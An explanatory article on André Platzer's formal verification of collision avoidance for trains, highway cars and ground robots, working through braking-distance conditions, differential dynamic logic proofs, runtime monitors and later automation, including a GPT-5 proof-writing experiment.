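# André Platzer's safety proofs for trains, cars and ground robots

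## How a moving machine is modelled and proved safe

André Platzer, a computer scientist at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University, develops logics and software for proving that computer-controlled machines move safely. He and his co-authors have proved that models of three kinds of vehicle avoid collisions. *European Train Control System* (2009), by Platzer and Quesel, covers trains. *Adaptive Cruise Control* (2011), by Loos, Platzer and Nistor, covers highway cars. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2017), by Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, covers wheeled robots and extends an analysis from 2013.

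Platzer's work belongs to formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves mathematically that a system meets its specification. For ordinary software, the specification concerns values in memory. A train controller is harder to verify because its specification concerns where the train ends up, which depends on both the software and the physics. A correct braking command can be fatal if it is sent half a second late. Platzer therefore models the computer and the vehicle together as a hybrid system, a single mathematical object in which the computer's discrete decisions steer continuous physical motion.

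### A vehicle and a barrier

Take a vehicle that drives straight towards a fixed barrier. Its speed is v and its distance from the barrier is d. Every so often an on-board computer reads both values and picks an acceleration, which then holds until the next decision. The computer can brake with guaranteed power b or speed up with acceleration A, and at most ε seconds pass between two decisions. Platzer's notation for such systems, the hybrid program, needs only a few lines for all of this:

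```
( ( a := −b  ∪  (?v = 0; a := 0)  ∪  (?safe; a := A) );
  t := 0;
  { d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1  &  v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε } )*
```

The top line is the controller, where ∪ marks a free choice between braking, staying put if the vehicle is already stopped, and accelerating if a condition named "safe" holds. A question mark introduces a test, and a run that fails its test is discarded. The next line resets a clock. The last line is the physics, where a prime means "rate of change". The distance shrinks at rate v, the speed changes at rate a, and the clock runs at rate 1. The part after the & sign limits the motion so that braking never makes the vehicle roll backwards and the clock never passes ε. The star repeats everything any number of times. The example closely resembles the stop-sign assistant that Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues (2015) develop in *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera*.

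The program specifies when the controller may accelerate but deliberately leaves open whether it does, so a proof about the program covers both cautious and aggressive driving software. The proof also covers a controller that reacts sooner than ε. The delay still needs an upper limit because, as Mitsch and colleagues point out, the controller might otherwise never run.

### "All runs" and "some run"

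Differential dynamic logic, or dL, is Platzer's language for stating what a hybrid program does. For a program α and a condition φ, the formula [α]φ is true if φ holds after every run of α, and ⟨α⟩φ is true if φ holds after at least one run.

For the barrier, the formula to prove is

d > v²/2b → [vehicle] d > 0

where "vehicle" stands for the program above. If the vehicle starts with enough room to brake, every run leaves it short of the barrier. A run may end at any instant, so the formula covers every moment of the journey and not just its end. This is a safety property: something bad never happens.

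A controller that never moves the vehicle would pass a safety proof, however, so liveness properties, which express that something good can or will happen, also matter. For example, ⟨vehicle⟩ d < 1 means that some run brings the vehicle within a metre of the barrier. The vehicle can get there if the controller makes the right choices, but the formula doesn't guarantee that it will. dL also allows nested formulas such as [α]⟨β⟩φ, which means that whatever α does, β can respond in a way that makes φ true.

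Two theorem provers, KeYmaera and its successor KeYmaera X, check proofs in dL. Platzer's survey *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012) says the name KeYmaera sounds like the Chimæra, the hybrid animal of Greek myth. In KeYmaera X, the soundness of every proof depends on a small core of code. *HHLPy* (2022), a paper on a rival verification tool, notes that Isabelle and Coq, two other provers, can check KeYmaera X's proofs independently. Such care is warranted, since *Chemical Case Studies in KeYmaera X* (2022) reports that many of the proof techniques it uses had predecessors that turned out to be unsound.

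### When the vehicle must brake

The condition "safe" must ensure that the vehicle has enough room to stop. A vehicle braking from speed v with constant deceleration b stops after v/b seconds. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it travels v²/(2b), which is 10 m at v = 10 m/s and b = 5 m/s². If the computer could react instantly, "safe" would only have to require that much room.

But suppose the computer decides to accelerate now. Up to ε seconds may pass before its next decision, and in that time the vehicle covers εv + Aε²/2 while its speed grows to v + Aε. Braking from the higher speed takes (v + Aε)²/2b. Adding the two distances and collecting terms gives the condition

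d > v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

With A = 2 m/s² and ε = 0.5 s, the vehicle travels 5.25 m before it can brake, reaches 11 m/s, and then needs 12.1 m to stop. The total is 17.35 m, which is 7.35 m more than the 10 m it would need if it braked immediately. A computer twice as fast (ε = 0.25 s) would reduce the total to about 13.6 m.

All three studies use this expression, adjusted for a train's target speed, a moving car ahead, or an obstacle approaching the robot.

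### The proof

Proving d > 0 for every run requires a stronger condition, an invariant, which holds at the start and which every control cycle preserves. Here the invariant is d > v²/2b, which means the vehicle can still stop in the distance it has left. Control cycles don't always preserve d > 0 alone, since a vehicle one metre from the barrier at 10 m/s satisfies it and is about to crash.

The first of three things to prove is that the invariant holds at the start, which is immediate because the formula assumes it. The second is that the invariant rules out a collision, which it does because v²/2b is never negative and so d must be positive.

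The main step is to show that one cycle preserves the invariant. An axiom of dL allows each branch to be proved separately, because a choice is safe exactly if every option is safe. A vehicle standing still stays where it is, so the invariant still holds. Under braking, the remaining distance and the distance needed to stop shrink by the same amount, so the margin between them doesn't change. Acceleration reduces the margin, most of all if it lasts the full ε seconds, and "safe" is true exactly when some margin would be left even then. For instance, a vehicle 18 m from the barrier and moving at 10 m/s may accelerate. Half a second later it is 12.75 m from the barrier, moving at 11 m/s, and needs 12.1 m to stop. The test now fails, so the controller has to brake, and the vehicle halts 65 cm short of the barrier.

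For this vehicle, the equations of motion have a simple solution, which KeYmaera can substitute. The position of a robot driving along a curve involves sines and cosines, and arithmetic with those is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every question in it. dL therefore has a method, the differential invariant, that avoids solving the equations. Quesel and colleagues explain the idea with two functions, f and g. If f starts above g and always grows at least as fast, it stays above g. Under braking, d changes at rate −v. The stopping distance v²/2b changes at rate v·v′/b, which is also −v because v′ = −b. The margin between d and the stopping distance therefore stays constant, and proving this doesn't require calculating the vehicle's position over time.

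Once the prover has taken the program apart in this way, only formulas about real numbers remain, and these must hold for all values of v, d, A, b and ε within the stated limits. A procedure called quantifier elimination, which goes back to the logician Alfred Tarski, can decide every such formula, but it is slow. Its worst-case running time grows doubly exponentially, and Renshaw, Loos and Platzer, in *Distributed Theorem Proving for Distributed Hybrid Systems*, call such procedures potentially "extremely expensive". When Mitsch and colleagues proved that a robot never hits a stationary obstacle, the arithmetic took 74 of the 89 seconds of computing time. For harder models, people have to help by abbreviating long terms or hiding facts that a step does not need.

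Even with decidable arithmetic, no algorithm can verify hybrid systems in general, as Quesel and colleagues note. Fully automatic tools work by restricting the kinds of system they accept. KeYmaera accepts more kinds and searches for proofs itself, but when the search fails the user has to step in, often by supplying an invariant.

A test drive at 10 m/s from 18 m checks one case. Simulation checks more cases with less effort, but it is less realistic and still covers only finitely many. Engineers also have to repeat the tests whenever something changes. The proof leaves v, A, b and ε as symbolic parameters instead of fixed numbers, so if a wet road cuts b from 5 to 4, the required distance rises to about 20.4 m and the same proof still holds. Test drives still have the advantage of running the real machine on a real road.

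### The model and the machine

The main objection to the method is that the theorem concerns a program of a few lines, while the vehicle has worn brake pads, a noisy range sensor and driving software that nobody derived from the program. Mitsch and Platzer (2016) concede in *ModelPlex* that "all bets are off" if the real system does not fit the model.

ModelPlex derives a runtime monitor from a proved model to test whether the running machine still behaves as the model allows. The monitor compares two successive sets of readings and checks whether some run of the model leads from one to the other. This is a ⟨α⟩ statement, and evaluating it directly on board would mean trying out choices and solving differential equations. The theorem prover does that work beforehand and produces an arithmetical formula, together with a proof that the formula is right. The onboard computer then only has to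 fill in numbers, which takes time proportional to the formula's length.

In the barrier example, suppose the vehicle has acceleration a for the t seconds between two readings. The model monitor checks that t is at most ε, that the speed has changed by a·t, and that the distance has shrunk by v·t + a·t²/2. A separate controller monitor checks each command before it reaches the motor. Full braking always passes, but acceleration passes only if d exceeds the distance required by the stopping condition. Say the vehicle is 15 m away at 10 m/s and its software commands full acceleration. The condition requires 17.35 m, so the monitor replaces the command with the fallback action, braking, and the vehicle stops with 5 m to spare. The check does not depend on how the software chose its command, so a proof about a tiny program can be useful for software far too complicated to verify.

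The monitor has to detect a bad command before the invariant is violated. Monitoring d > 0 is too late, because that test fails only once the vehicle has hit the barrier. Monitoring the invariant itself is also too late, because a vehicle at 10 m/s with 9 m left has already violated it and can no longer stop.

Mitsch and Platzer generated controller monitors for earlier models of all three vehicle types. The robot's monitor, generated automatically in KeYmaera X, had 108 arithmetical, comparison and logical operators, which is a small load for a modern processor. They tested the method on a simulated water tank that must not overflow. The controller monitor detected an unsafe inflow command and drained the tank instead. Later, an unmodelled disturbance raised the inflow, and the model monitor detected it at the next reading, two seconds after it began. The fallback still kept the tank from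 overflowing because the disturbance was small. A simulated tank is weak evidence about vehicles, but Bohrer, Tan and colleagues later extended the approach to verified executable code in *VeriPhy* (2018) and ran it on commodity robot hardware.

The small disturbance in the tank matters because a monitor can detect a mismatch too late. Suppose the vehicle is 12 m from the barrier at 10 m/s and brakes, as the model permits, but the brakes deliver only 3 m/s² instead of the modelled 5. Half a second later the speed is 8.5 m/s instead of the predicted 7.5, and the monitor raises the alarm. The vehicle now needs 12 m to stop and has about 7.4 m left. The fallback is to brake, but the vehicle is already braking, so it hits the barrier at over 5 m/s. ModelPlex has a further check for such cases, the prediction monitor. Before each command takes effect, it tests whether deviations within a stated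 bound could make the next state unsafe. This requires someone to supply a correct bound. An engineer who knows that the brakes can weaken to 3 m/s² would do better to use that figure in the model from the start and accept a required distance of about 25.4 m.

Successive sensor readings never match an ideal model exactly, so a monitor without tolerance would trigger the fallback all the time. Mitsch and Platzer therefore write the expected measurement error into the model, and the proof then covers every error up to that size. The monitor can miss a larger error if it is consistent. For example, if a range sensor always reports 5 m too much, the reported distance still shrinks at the right rate, so every comparison between successive readings succeeds. At a true distance of 15 m, the monitor receives 20 m, which is more than the required 17.35 m, and lets the vehicle accelerate into a position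 from which it cannot stop in time.

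## Trains: when braking must start

On a railway, the barrier that a vehicle must not pass can move. The European Train Control System (ETCS) is a standard for automatic train protection. In level 3, the version that Platzer and Quesel modelled, a control centre tells each train by radio how far it may go and extends this permission as the track ahead clears. The onboard computer must calculate when to start braking if no extension comes. Nitsch, Beichler and colleagues explain in *Model-based Systems Engineering with Matlab/Simulink in the Railway Sector* that a driver cannot judge this by eye, because trains are heavy, steel wheels have little grip on steel rails, and the stopping distance is longer than the stretch of track the driver can see.

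### From many trains to one

The control centre, or radio block controller, gives each train a movement authority. This consists of an end point e, a speed limit d that applies beyond e, and a recommended speed r. With d = 0, the train must stop by e. A positive d suits places where a train only has to slow down, such as a tunnel in which it will pass a freight train with pressure-sensitive cargo. The train may exceed r for a short time, since r is only advice. The safety property concerns the other two values and the train's position p:

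p ≥ e → v ≤ d

If the authorities never overlap and every train stays within its own, no two trains can collide. Platzer and Quesel can therefore prove safety for any number of trains without modelling a whole network. They prove that a single train stays within its authority for any permitted values of its parameters. They don't need to model gates and switches either, because the control centre can refuse to extend a train's authority when, for example, a gate is open.

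The control centre in the model deals with one train and never compares two authorities, so the proofs assume that authorities don't overlap. A real control centre can ensure this only if it has a safe estimate of where each train's rear end is. Platzer and Quesel expect such properties to be much easier to prove than those of the moving train.

### Three missing conditions

Platzer and Quesel start with a rough model they call a skeleton. In each control cycle, the speed regulator picks an acceleration between −b and A, or between −b and 0 if the train is above its recommended speed. The automatic train protection then overrides this choice with full braking if the distance to e is at most SB (for "start braking") or if the control centre has sent an emergency message. The control centre may replace the authority at any time.

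The skeleton is unsafe because it restricts neither SB nor the new authorities. For example, the control centre may order a train at full speed to stop on the spot. To find the missing restrictions, Platzer and Quesel began with the physics and asked from which states full braking keeps the train within its authority. The proof calculus reduced this question about future motion to a condition on the present state:

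v² − d² ≤ 2b(e − p)

A state that satisfies this condition is called controllable. A train travelling at 60 m/s (216 km/h) and braking at b = 1 m/s² needs 1,800 m if it must stop by e, and 1,000 m if it may pass e at 40 m/s.

The next restriction applies to the control centre. When it replaces an authority with end point e₀ and limit d₀ by a new one with e and d, the new values must satisfy

d₀² − d² ≤ 2b(e − e₀)

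The condition ensures that a train passing the old end point at the old limit could still slow down to the new limit in time. If the old authority allowed 40 m/s beyond its end, a new one that demands a stop must end at least 800 m further on. The condition doesn't depend on the train's actual position or speed, because radio messages can arrive late or get lost and the control centre may not know them precisely. As a result, it also rules out some safe changes. A train 10 km from its end point could easily stop 1 km sooner, but the rule forbids an authority that demands this.

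What remains is the braking point. Platzer and Quesel first proved that a suitable one exists: whatever authority the control centre issues within the rule, and whatever acceleration the speed regulator picks, some value of SB keeps the train safe. They then derived the exact requirement:

SB ≥ (v² − d²)/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

This is the stopping condition from the barrier example with a target speed added. For the train above, with d = 0, A = 0.5 m/s² and ε = 1 s, it gives about 1,890 m. The condition of the brakes affects this distance far more than the computer's reaction time, which accounts for only 90 m of it. Halving ε would shorten it by just 45 m.

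Platzer and Quesel proved that their conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, whereas a safety proof usually shows only that conditions are sufficient and leaves open whether they are stricter than they need to be. Full braking is safe if and only if the state is controllable, so a train that violates the inequality by a metre will pass e too fast even if it brakes at once. If SB is smaller than required, the train may still accelerate at some position from which it can't recover. If a new authority breaks the rule, some train that could obey the old authority can't obey the new one. An engineer therefore can't loosen any of the three conditions without changing the model.

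The equivalence for SB assumes the worst case, a train that accelerates at full power until the last moment. A train above its recommended speed may only coast or brake, so 1,860 m would be enough.

### The proofs and their cost

Under these three conditions, Platzer and Quesel proved that a train that starts in a controllable state always stays within its authority. The proof uses controllability as its invariant. Braking and accelerating preserve it for the same reasons as in the barrier example, and the rule for the control centre ensures that a change of authority preserves it too. KeYmaera completed the proof automatically in about four minutes.

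| What the proof establishes | User interactions | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Full braking is safe exactly in controllable states | 0 | 1.3 |
| A safe braking point always exists | 8 | 133.4 |
| The formula for the braking point is exact | 0 | 86.8 |
| Safety of the complete model | 0 | 249.9 |
| Liveness | 4 | 27.3 |
| The model covers a proportional-integral controller | 19 | 766.2 |
| Safety with a proportional-integral controller | 16 | 509.0 |
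| Safety with disturbances | 5 | 389.9 |

The liveness theorem is that for every point P on the track, some run of the model takes the train to P or beyond. It rules out conditions so strict that the train could never get anywhere. Because it is a ⟨α⟩ statement, it doesn't guarantee that the train will arrive if the control centre is slow to extend the train's movement authority, and it sets no limit on the journey time.

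The two most laborious proofs concern the speed regulator. Real trains use a proportional-integral controller, which sets the acceleration from the current gap between actual and recommended speed and the accumulated past gaps. Engineers routinely use such controllers, but Platzer and Quesel called formal proofs of their correctness an "essentially unsolved problem". Under this controller the acceleration changes continuously, while the simpler model holds it constant during each cycle. Platzer and Quesel proved that for every run of the proportional-integral controller, the simpler model has a run that brings the train to the same place at the same time, though possibly at a different speed. A separate proof shows that the train stays within its authority under the proportional-integral controller as long as the automatic train protection can still override the controller.

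Another extension deals with wind, friction and imprecise engines. It allows the actual acceleration to exceed the commanded one by up to u, or to fall short of it by a similarly bounded amount, and to vary from moment to moment. Too little acceleration is harmless, so only u enters the conditions, where b − u replaces b and A + u replaces A. With u = 0.2 m/s², the train in the example must start braking about 2,363 m before e, 473 m earlier than without disturbances. Because the disturbance can vary arbitrarily, the equations of motion have no single solution to substitute, so the proof uses a differential invariant instead.

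### Was the official specification unsafe?

Platzer and Quesel took the protocol from the official ETCS specification of 2002. They write that the specification does not state the conditions they found, and they describe their final model as containing "bug-fixes". The skeleton is their own formal model of an informal document, and it is unsafe because it leaves the braking point and the authorities open. Anyone who builds a train has to choose a braking point, and they did not examine what manufacturers had chosen, so their study is no evidence that trains were running under a defective protocol.

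Later versions of the specification do cover the calculation. According to Nitsch and colleagues, chapter 3.13 of the 2012 version defines how the onboard computer monitors speed and distance. The emergency brake deceleration curve gives the highest speed at each position from which the train can still stop in time. Their Simulink model of the calculation works backwards from the target, using the same relation between speed, distance and deceleration as the controllability condition. Instead of Platzer and Quesel's single value b, the specification uses a table of decelerations that depend on speed and position. The onboard computer also intervenes somewhat before the train reaches the curve, partly because brake force takes time to build up.

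A formal model is still useful because the specification remained a natural-language document. Nitsch and colleagues blame its ambiguities for high development costs and incompatible products from different manufacturers. In 2009, Platzer and Quesel also argued that their proofs were urgent because the "upcoming" level 3 would replace all earlier trackside safety measures. The braking conditions don't depend on that forecast and apply wherever a train has to stop or slow down by a known point.

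### Air brakes, slopes and curves

*Online Verification of Control Parameter Calculations in Communication Based Train Control System* (2011) criticizes the ETCS model for including few of the parameters that real control functions use. The model leaves out slopes, train length and the gradual build-up of braking power, all of which later studies added.

Freight trains brake by changing the air pressure in a pipe that runs along the train. The change takes time to reach the last car, so longer trains take longer to brake with full force. If the brakes in the example take 10 s to build up evenly to 1 m/s², and the train accelerates for one second beforehand, it needs about 2,190 m to stop. The 2009 model can account for such a delay with a larger ε, but it then assumes that the train accelerates throughout. With ε = 11 s, the required distance is about 2,835 m, which is safe but makes the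 train start braking some 650 m earlier than necessary.

In 2017, Mitsch, Gario and colleagues modelled the build-up of brake pressure directly, along with train length and mass, in *Formal Verification of Train Control with Air Pressure Brakes*. They based their model on one from the Federal Railroad Administration, the US regulator, and proved in KeYmaera X that their controller always avoids collisions. They restricted the model to flat terrain and left out rolling, air and curve resistance, which only make a train stop sooner.

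The same simplification doesn't work for slopes, because a downhill slope makes the train stop later. In 2022, Aditi Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer verified the regulator's freight train model with all its relevant forces, including slope, track curvature, air brakes and resistance. Platzer's project page, *Case Study*, describes this as the first such proof. A slope may push the train forward while brake pressure is still building up, and air resistance fades as the train slows down. To limit the effort, the three researchers first verified a more general mathematical model and then substituted the specific forces into the result.

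*Designing a Verified Train Protection System* (2023), an account of this work, reports that no train overshot its authority in any of the scenarios checked, as the proof predicts. Simulated scenarios are more informative about undershoot, which is how far short of the end point a train stops, because a safety theorem doesn't limit it. A railroad can insert the values for its own trains and tracks, and a verified conversion then turns the result into executable code.

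### Letting the computer find the conditions

In the studies above, people had to work out the braking conditions themselves. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) automated this step for a simplified version of the ETCS train. The user writes the model with blanks for the starting condition and for the tests that permit acceleration and braking, and CESAR fills them in.

CESAR treats control as a game between the controller and its environment. The ideal starting condition covers every state from which a perfect controller can stay safe forever. Calculating it directly would require following an unlimited number of control cycles, so CESAR first solves a simpler game in which the controller picks one action and sticks to it. For a train, the useful action is braking. Braking in every cycle is the same as braking once for a long time, so the loop is no longer needed and a short calculation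 gives e − p > v²/2b. CESAR then permits acceleration whenever the train would still meet this condition after accelerating for one full cycle. This gives the same braking point as in 2009 for the case d = 0. The calculation took 14 seconds, and KeYmaera X checked the completed model in another 9.

Restricting the player to one action could have made the conditions too strict. Platzer and Quesel had proved that their condition is exact for a train that brakes, and intuitively, accelerating can't help. Kabra and colleagues made this intuition formal by comparing two copies of the train, one that always brakes and one that may do anything, and showing that the braking copy never ends up closer to danger than the other. They still did these optimality tests by hand.

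The train is also a convenient example because braking forever is always its safest choice. Other machines must switch between actions to stay safe. CESAR can handle a limited number of switches. It found safe conditions for all eight of its test problems and optimal ones for six. But the train in its test problem has a fixed end point and no control centre, so it did not have to find the rule for new authorities.

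Another method uses numerical software that quickly calculates which states a machine can reach. Such software rounds its numbers, and nobody has formally verified it. In *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates*, Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) use it to propose a safe region, then certify the result with logic. The key step is to show that every state reachable within one control cycle lies inside a permitted region. They proved a theorem that reduces this step to a check KeYmaera X can do quickly, but in their two examples they verified the containment visually and did not do the formal check. Neither example is a train, although one, a point mass pushed along a line, has nearly the same equations of motion. Their regions also apply only to specific numerical values, whereas the ETCS conditions hold for any permitted b, A and ε.

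For models with more complicated physics, the proof itself is often the bottleneck. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, to write the proofs. GPT-5 writes a proof script and KeYmaera X runs it. If the script fails, GPT-5 summarises what went wrong and tries again. A mistaken script cannot yield a false theorem, because KeYmaera X checks every step. The system proved all five test problems, including one about a train, none of which KeYmaera X could prove with its existing automation. Without the summaries, it proved only two and failed on the train problem.

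The train in this study has resistance that depends on speed and an air brake that builds up gradually. Two sets of four parallel attempts at the proof used 150 calls to GPT-5, cost about $12 and took 75 minutes in total. In a second experiment, the system also had to find the control conditions. It used a method from *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025), which works backwards from the goal and calculates at each step which states still allow the controller to win. The system solved four of the five problems. The train problem took 89 calls and 41 minutes, and cost $5.50.

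This train problem is easier than it looks, because the train has an ordinary brake that works at once as well as the air brake, and the track has no slopes. Resistance and the air brake can therefore only help the train stop. Kabra and colleagues also told GPT-5 to look for a solution that ignores both and relies on continuous braking. The starting condition in their model, e − p > v²/2b, where b is the power of the ordinary brake, is the 2009 condition for a train that has to stop. The experiment shows that a language model can carry out a difficult proof cheaply once people have supplied the model and the main idea. It did not test whether GPT-5 could find the braking point for a freight train on a downhill slope, which Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer had worked out in 2022.

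## Cars: keeping a safe distance in traffic

On a railway, a control centre keeps trains apart by assigning each one its own stretch of track. Cars have no such control centre, so each car has to keep a safe distance from the car ahead, which is also moving and may brake at any moment. Loos and colleagues studied adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic in front of it. They wanted a safety proof for a highway with any number of cars and lanes, and they started with two cars.

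### Two cars in one lane

The leader drives at speed v_l and may do whatever its engine and brakes allow, from accelerating at A to braking at B. The follower drives at v_f. Brakes vary from car to car, so the follower can count on a braking power of only b, which is at most B. It may always brake, but while it is moving it may hold its speed or accelerate only if the gap to the leader exceeds

v_f²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv_f) − v_l²/2B

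The first two terms are the stopping condition for a fixed barrier. The last term is the distance the leader covers if it brakes as hard as it can. The condition includes this distance because the follower only has to stop short of where the leader stops.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with b = 6 m/s², B = 9 m/s², A = 3 m/s² and ε = 0.5 s. In the worst case the follower needs about 98 m to stop and the leader needs 50 m, so the gap must exceed 48 m. If every car could brake at exactly 9 m/s², the half-second delay would still require a gap of 20.5 m. Uncertainty about the brakes adds more than 27 m to that.

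The invariant leaves out the allowance for delay and requires the gap to exceed v_f²/2b − v_l²/2B, which is 25 m in the example. With that gap, the follower would stop behind the leader if both braked now. Comparing stopping points works only because b is at most B. Otherwise, a fast follower with good brakes could hit a slow leader with bad brakes before stopping, even if the follower's stopping point was behind the leader's.

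### From two cars to a highway

The next model has a single lane with any number of cars in a fixed order, each reacting only to the car directly ahead. The concern is that reaction delays add up. If the first of ten cars brakes and each driver takes half a second to respond to the car in front, the tenth car starts braking 4.5 s after the first.

Delays add up along the line of cars without adding to the danger. The tenth car has to make up only for its own delay, because its gap already allows for the ninth car braking at full power at the worst possible moment, for whatever reason. However late the ninth car reacts, it can't stop in less distance than B allows.

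A short calculation extends this to all the cars further ahead. If car 3 is safely behind car 2, its stopping point under braking b is behind car 2's stopping point under braking B. Car 2 would travel at least as far under the weaker braking b, and even then it would stop behind car 1. So car 3 is also safely behind car 1, and the same reasoning applies to each car further ahead.

Ordinary dL needs a separate variable for every quantity, so a proof could cover five cars but not an arbitrary number. Loos and colleagues therefore used quantified dL, an extension in which x(i), v(i) and a(i) are the position, speed and acceleration of car i. The line

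∀i  ( x(i)′ = v(i), v(i)′ = a(i) )

moves every car at once, and a similar line sets all their accelerations. The theorem for the lane is

∀i (i ≪ L(i)) → [lane] ∀i (i ≪ L\*(i))

Here i ≪ j means that car i is safely behind car j, L(i) is the car directly ahead of i, and L\*(i) is any car ahead of i. If every car starts safely behind the one directly ahead, every car stays safely behind all the cars ahead of it.

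In the third model, cars can enter and leave the lane. Each car has a bit that records whether it exists in the lane, and the model can switch the bit on or off between control cycles. The fourth model puts any number of such lanes side by side. A car that changes lanes appears in the new lane, exists in both for a while, and then disappears from the old one.

Lane changes can create a conflict among three cars that doesn't arise between two. If cars had to make room for merging cars, a car with one car merging in front of it and another behind it at the same time would have to slow down for the first and speed up for the second. Loos and colleagues avoid this conflict by never requiring a car to make room. A car may enter a lane only if it will be a safe distance behind its new leader and its new follower will be a safe distance behind it. At 30 m/s, with the values above, it needs more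 than 25 m both ahead and behind.

The follower then has less than the 48 m it needs to keep its speed, so it must brake. In the model it does so immediately, because all cars make a new decision as soon as another car enters. A real car might be accelerating and notice the entering car half a second later, and then 25 m could be too little. Loos and colleagues list asynchronous sensors among the problems they left for future work.

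### Which proofs a computer has checked

KeYmaera checked only the two-car proof because it could not handle an unlimited number of cars. Loos and colleagues extended the result to the other three models in what Renshaw and colleagues call a "formal but fully manual paper-proof".

Later in 2011, Renshaw and colleagues built KeYmaeraD, a prover for quantified dL, and used it to check a version of the third model, one lane with cars entering and leaving. They wrote a script of about 400 lines, and a laptop completed the proof in 40 seconds. To make the proof work, they simplified the model by assuming that each car has access to the position and speed of all the others in its lane, and that all cars brake at exactly the same rate. The machine-checked proof therefore covers cars that need a gap of 20.5 m in the example, but not cars with uncertain brakes, which need 48 m. Neither study reports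 a machine-checked proof for several lanes.

The work on KeYmaeraD also shows why machine checking is useful. Renshaw and colleagues found a simpler proof than the one on paper. They also noticed that their first invariant did not obviously rule out a collision, so they added the missing condition and reran the script with minimal changes. An erratum of January 2012 corrects an unsound proof rule for loops printed in their article. KeYmaeraD had always used the correct rule, so the results still hold.

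### What the theorem requires of other drivers

The models assume straight lanes, exact sensor readings that arrive within ε, and engines and brakes that respond at once. They also assume that every car obeys the controller. But a car that keeps its distance won't hit the car ahead even if that car has a reckless human driver, because the models allow the leader to brake and accelerate freely. The car can't protect itself from a driver behind who follows too closely. If a driver cuts in 10 m ahead at the same speed, the entry test fails and the theorem no longer applies. It also doesn't apply if the leader crashes into something and stops faster than its brakes could stop it. A follower at 30 m/s would need a gap of up to 98 m to avoid a collision in that case. Platzer's group writes on its project page, Symbolaris' *Toward a Driver's License Test for Robotic Cars*, that some press reports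 exaggerated the results.

Updates within ε are hard to guarantee by radio because any message can get lost. *Efficiency Analysis of Formally Verified Adaptive Cruise Controllers* (Loos, Witmer and colleagues, 2013) therefore adds a timeout T, after which the driver has to take over. Each time a message arrives, the controller calculates the highest acceleration that is safe for the next T seconds even if the leader is braking at full power. The KeYmaera proof that the two cars never collide took 334 user interactions and 24 seconds of computing time. A separate proof by hand shows that any higher acceleration could cause a crash.

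A short timeout T hands control to the driver too often, while a long one forces the car to drive cautiously. The distance between the cars also matters, because in the study's radio model about 96% of messages arrive over 50 m, 42% over 100 m and only 4% over 150 m. The researchers measured efficiency as the share of the range between full braking and full acceleration that the controller can safely use, and counted a handover to the driver as zero. With ten messages a second, A = 2 m/s² and B = 10 m/s², the best timeout was 3.2 s, which gave an efficiency of 0.709.

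That figure is an average over speeds from 45 to 75 mph and distances up to 200 m, with all combinations equally likely. It would be a poor choice for dense traffic. With T = 3.2 s, a car at 30 m/s can hold its speed only if it is at least 96 m behind an equally fast leader, and at 48 m it would have to brake at 3.75 m/s². Messages are also much more reliable at short range, so a shorter timeout would work better there. The researchers suggest a timeout that varies with distance.

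### The same formula at Mobileye

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They work at Mobileye, which develops driver assistance and self-driving technology. They argue against relying on test drives because a car would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show that it causes at most one death per billion hours, and would have to start again after every change to its planning software.

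RSS also has a minimum distance for two cars driving in the same direction. In the notation used here, it is

εv_f + Aε²/2 + (v_f + Aε)²/2b − v_l²/2B

Expanding the square gives (v_f + Aε)²/2b = v_f²/2b + (A/b)(Aε²/2 + εv_f), so the whole expression equals the 2011 control condition.

Braun (2018) explains in *Minimum safe distance* that the first version of the RSS paper made the distance too long by Aε²/2, because its derivation treated the follower as if it drove at its highest speed during the whole reaction time. An engineer at a car parts company spotted the mistake. The error is less than 40 cm in the example, and a safety proof would not have revealed it, because a longer distance is also safe. Only a proof that the condition is necessary, like the one for trains, can rule out such errors.

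Loos and colleagues use the formula to prove that no cars collide if all of them obey the controller. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues apply it to mixed traffic, where a car hemmed in on all sides cannot avoid a neighbour that drives into it. They therefore define who is to blame for an accident and aim to guarantee that a car following the rules never causes one. If everyone follows the rules, there are no accidents. RSS's proofs are done by hand, but its rules also cover oncoming traffic, sideways movement and pedestrians hidden behind parked cars, which the 2011 models leave out.

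Both approaches let a car deal with its neighbours one at a time. An RSS car calculates a limit on its acceleration for each neighbour and obeys the strictest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this would fail if a car also had to speed up whenever another approached fast from behind, since it might have to brake for the car ahead at the same time. Two simultaneous lane changes can cause the same conflict.

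Neither formula determines what B should be. A follower can't know how good the leader's brakes are, and a low estimate puts it at risk of hitting a car that brakes harder. A very high estimate means treating every car ahead as if it were standing still, which raises the required gap in the example from 48 m towards 98 m and would bring normal traffic to a halt. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the value. A proof with symbolic parameters holds for whatever value regulators choose, but they still have to decide which risk to accept.

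### From models to driving software

Autoware is an open-source self-driving system that researchers and companies use on real vehicles. Its planning software describes a path as a series of waypoints, each with a position and a speed, and a controller node turns them into steering and acceleration commands. In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, Ishii (2026) examined how closely this node's behavior matches a model with proved properties.

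Ishii adapted the model from one for ground robots. The adapted model gives a waypoint's position relative to the vehicle, x metres ahead and y metres to the left. If the vehicle drives at speed v along an arc of curvature k, then x′ = v(ky − 1) and y′ = −vkx. These equations contain no sines or cosines, which makes the proofs manageable. The model's controller may choose any curvature that leads close enough to the waypoint, and any acceleration that leaves enough distance to reach the right speed.

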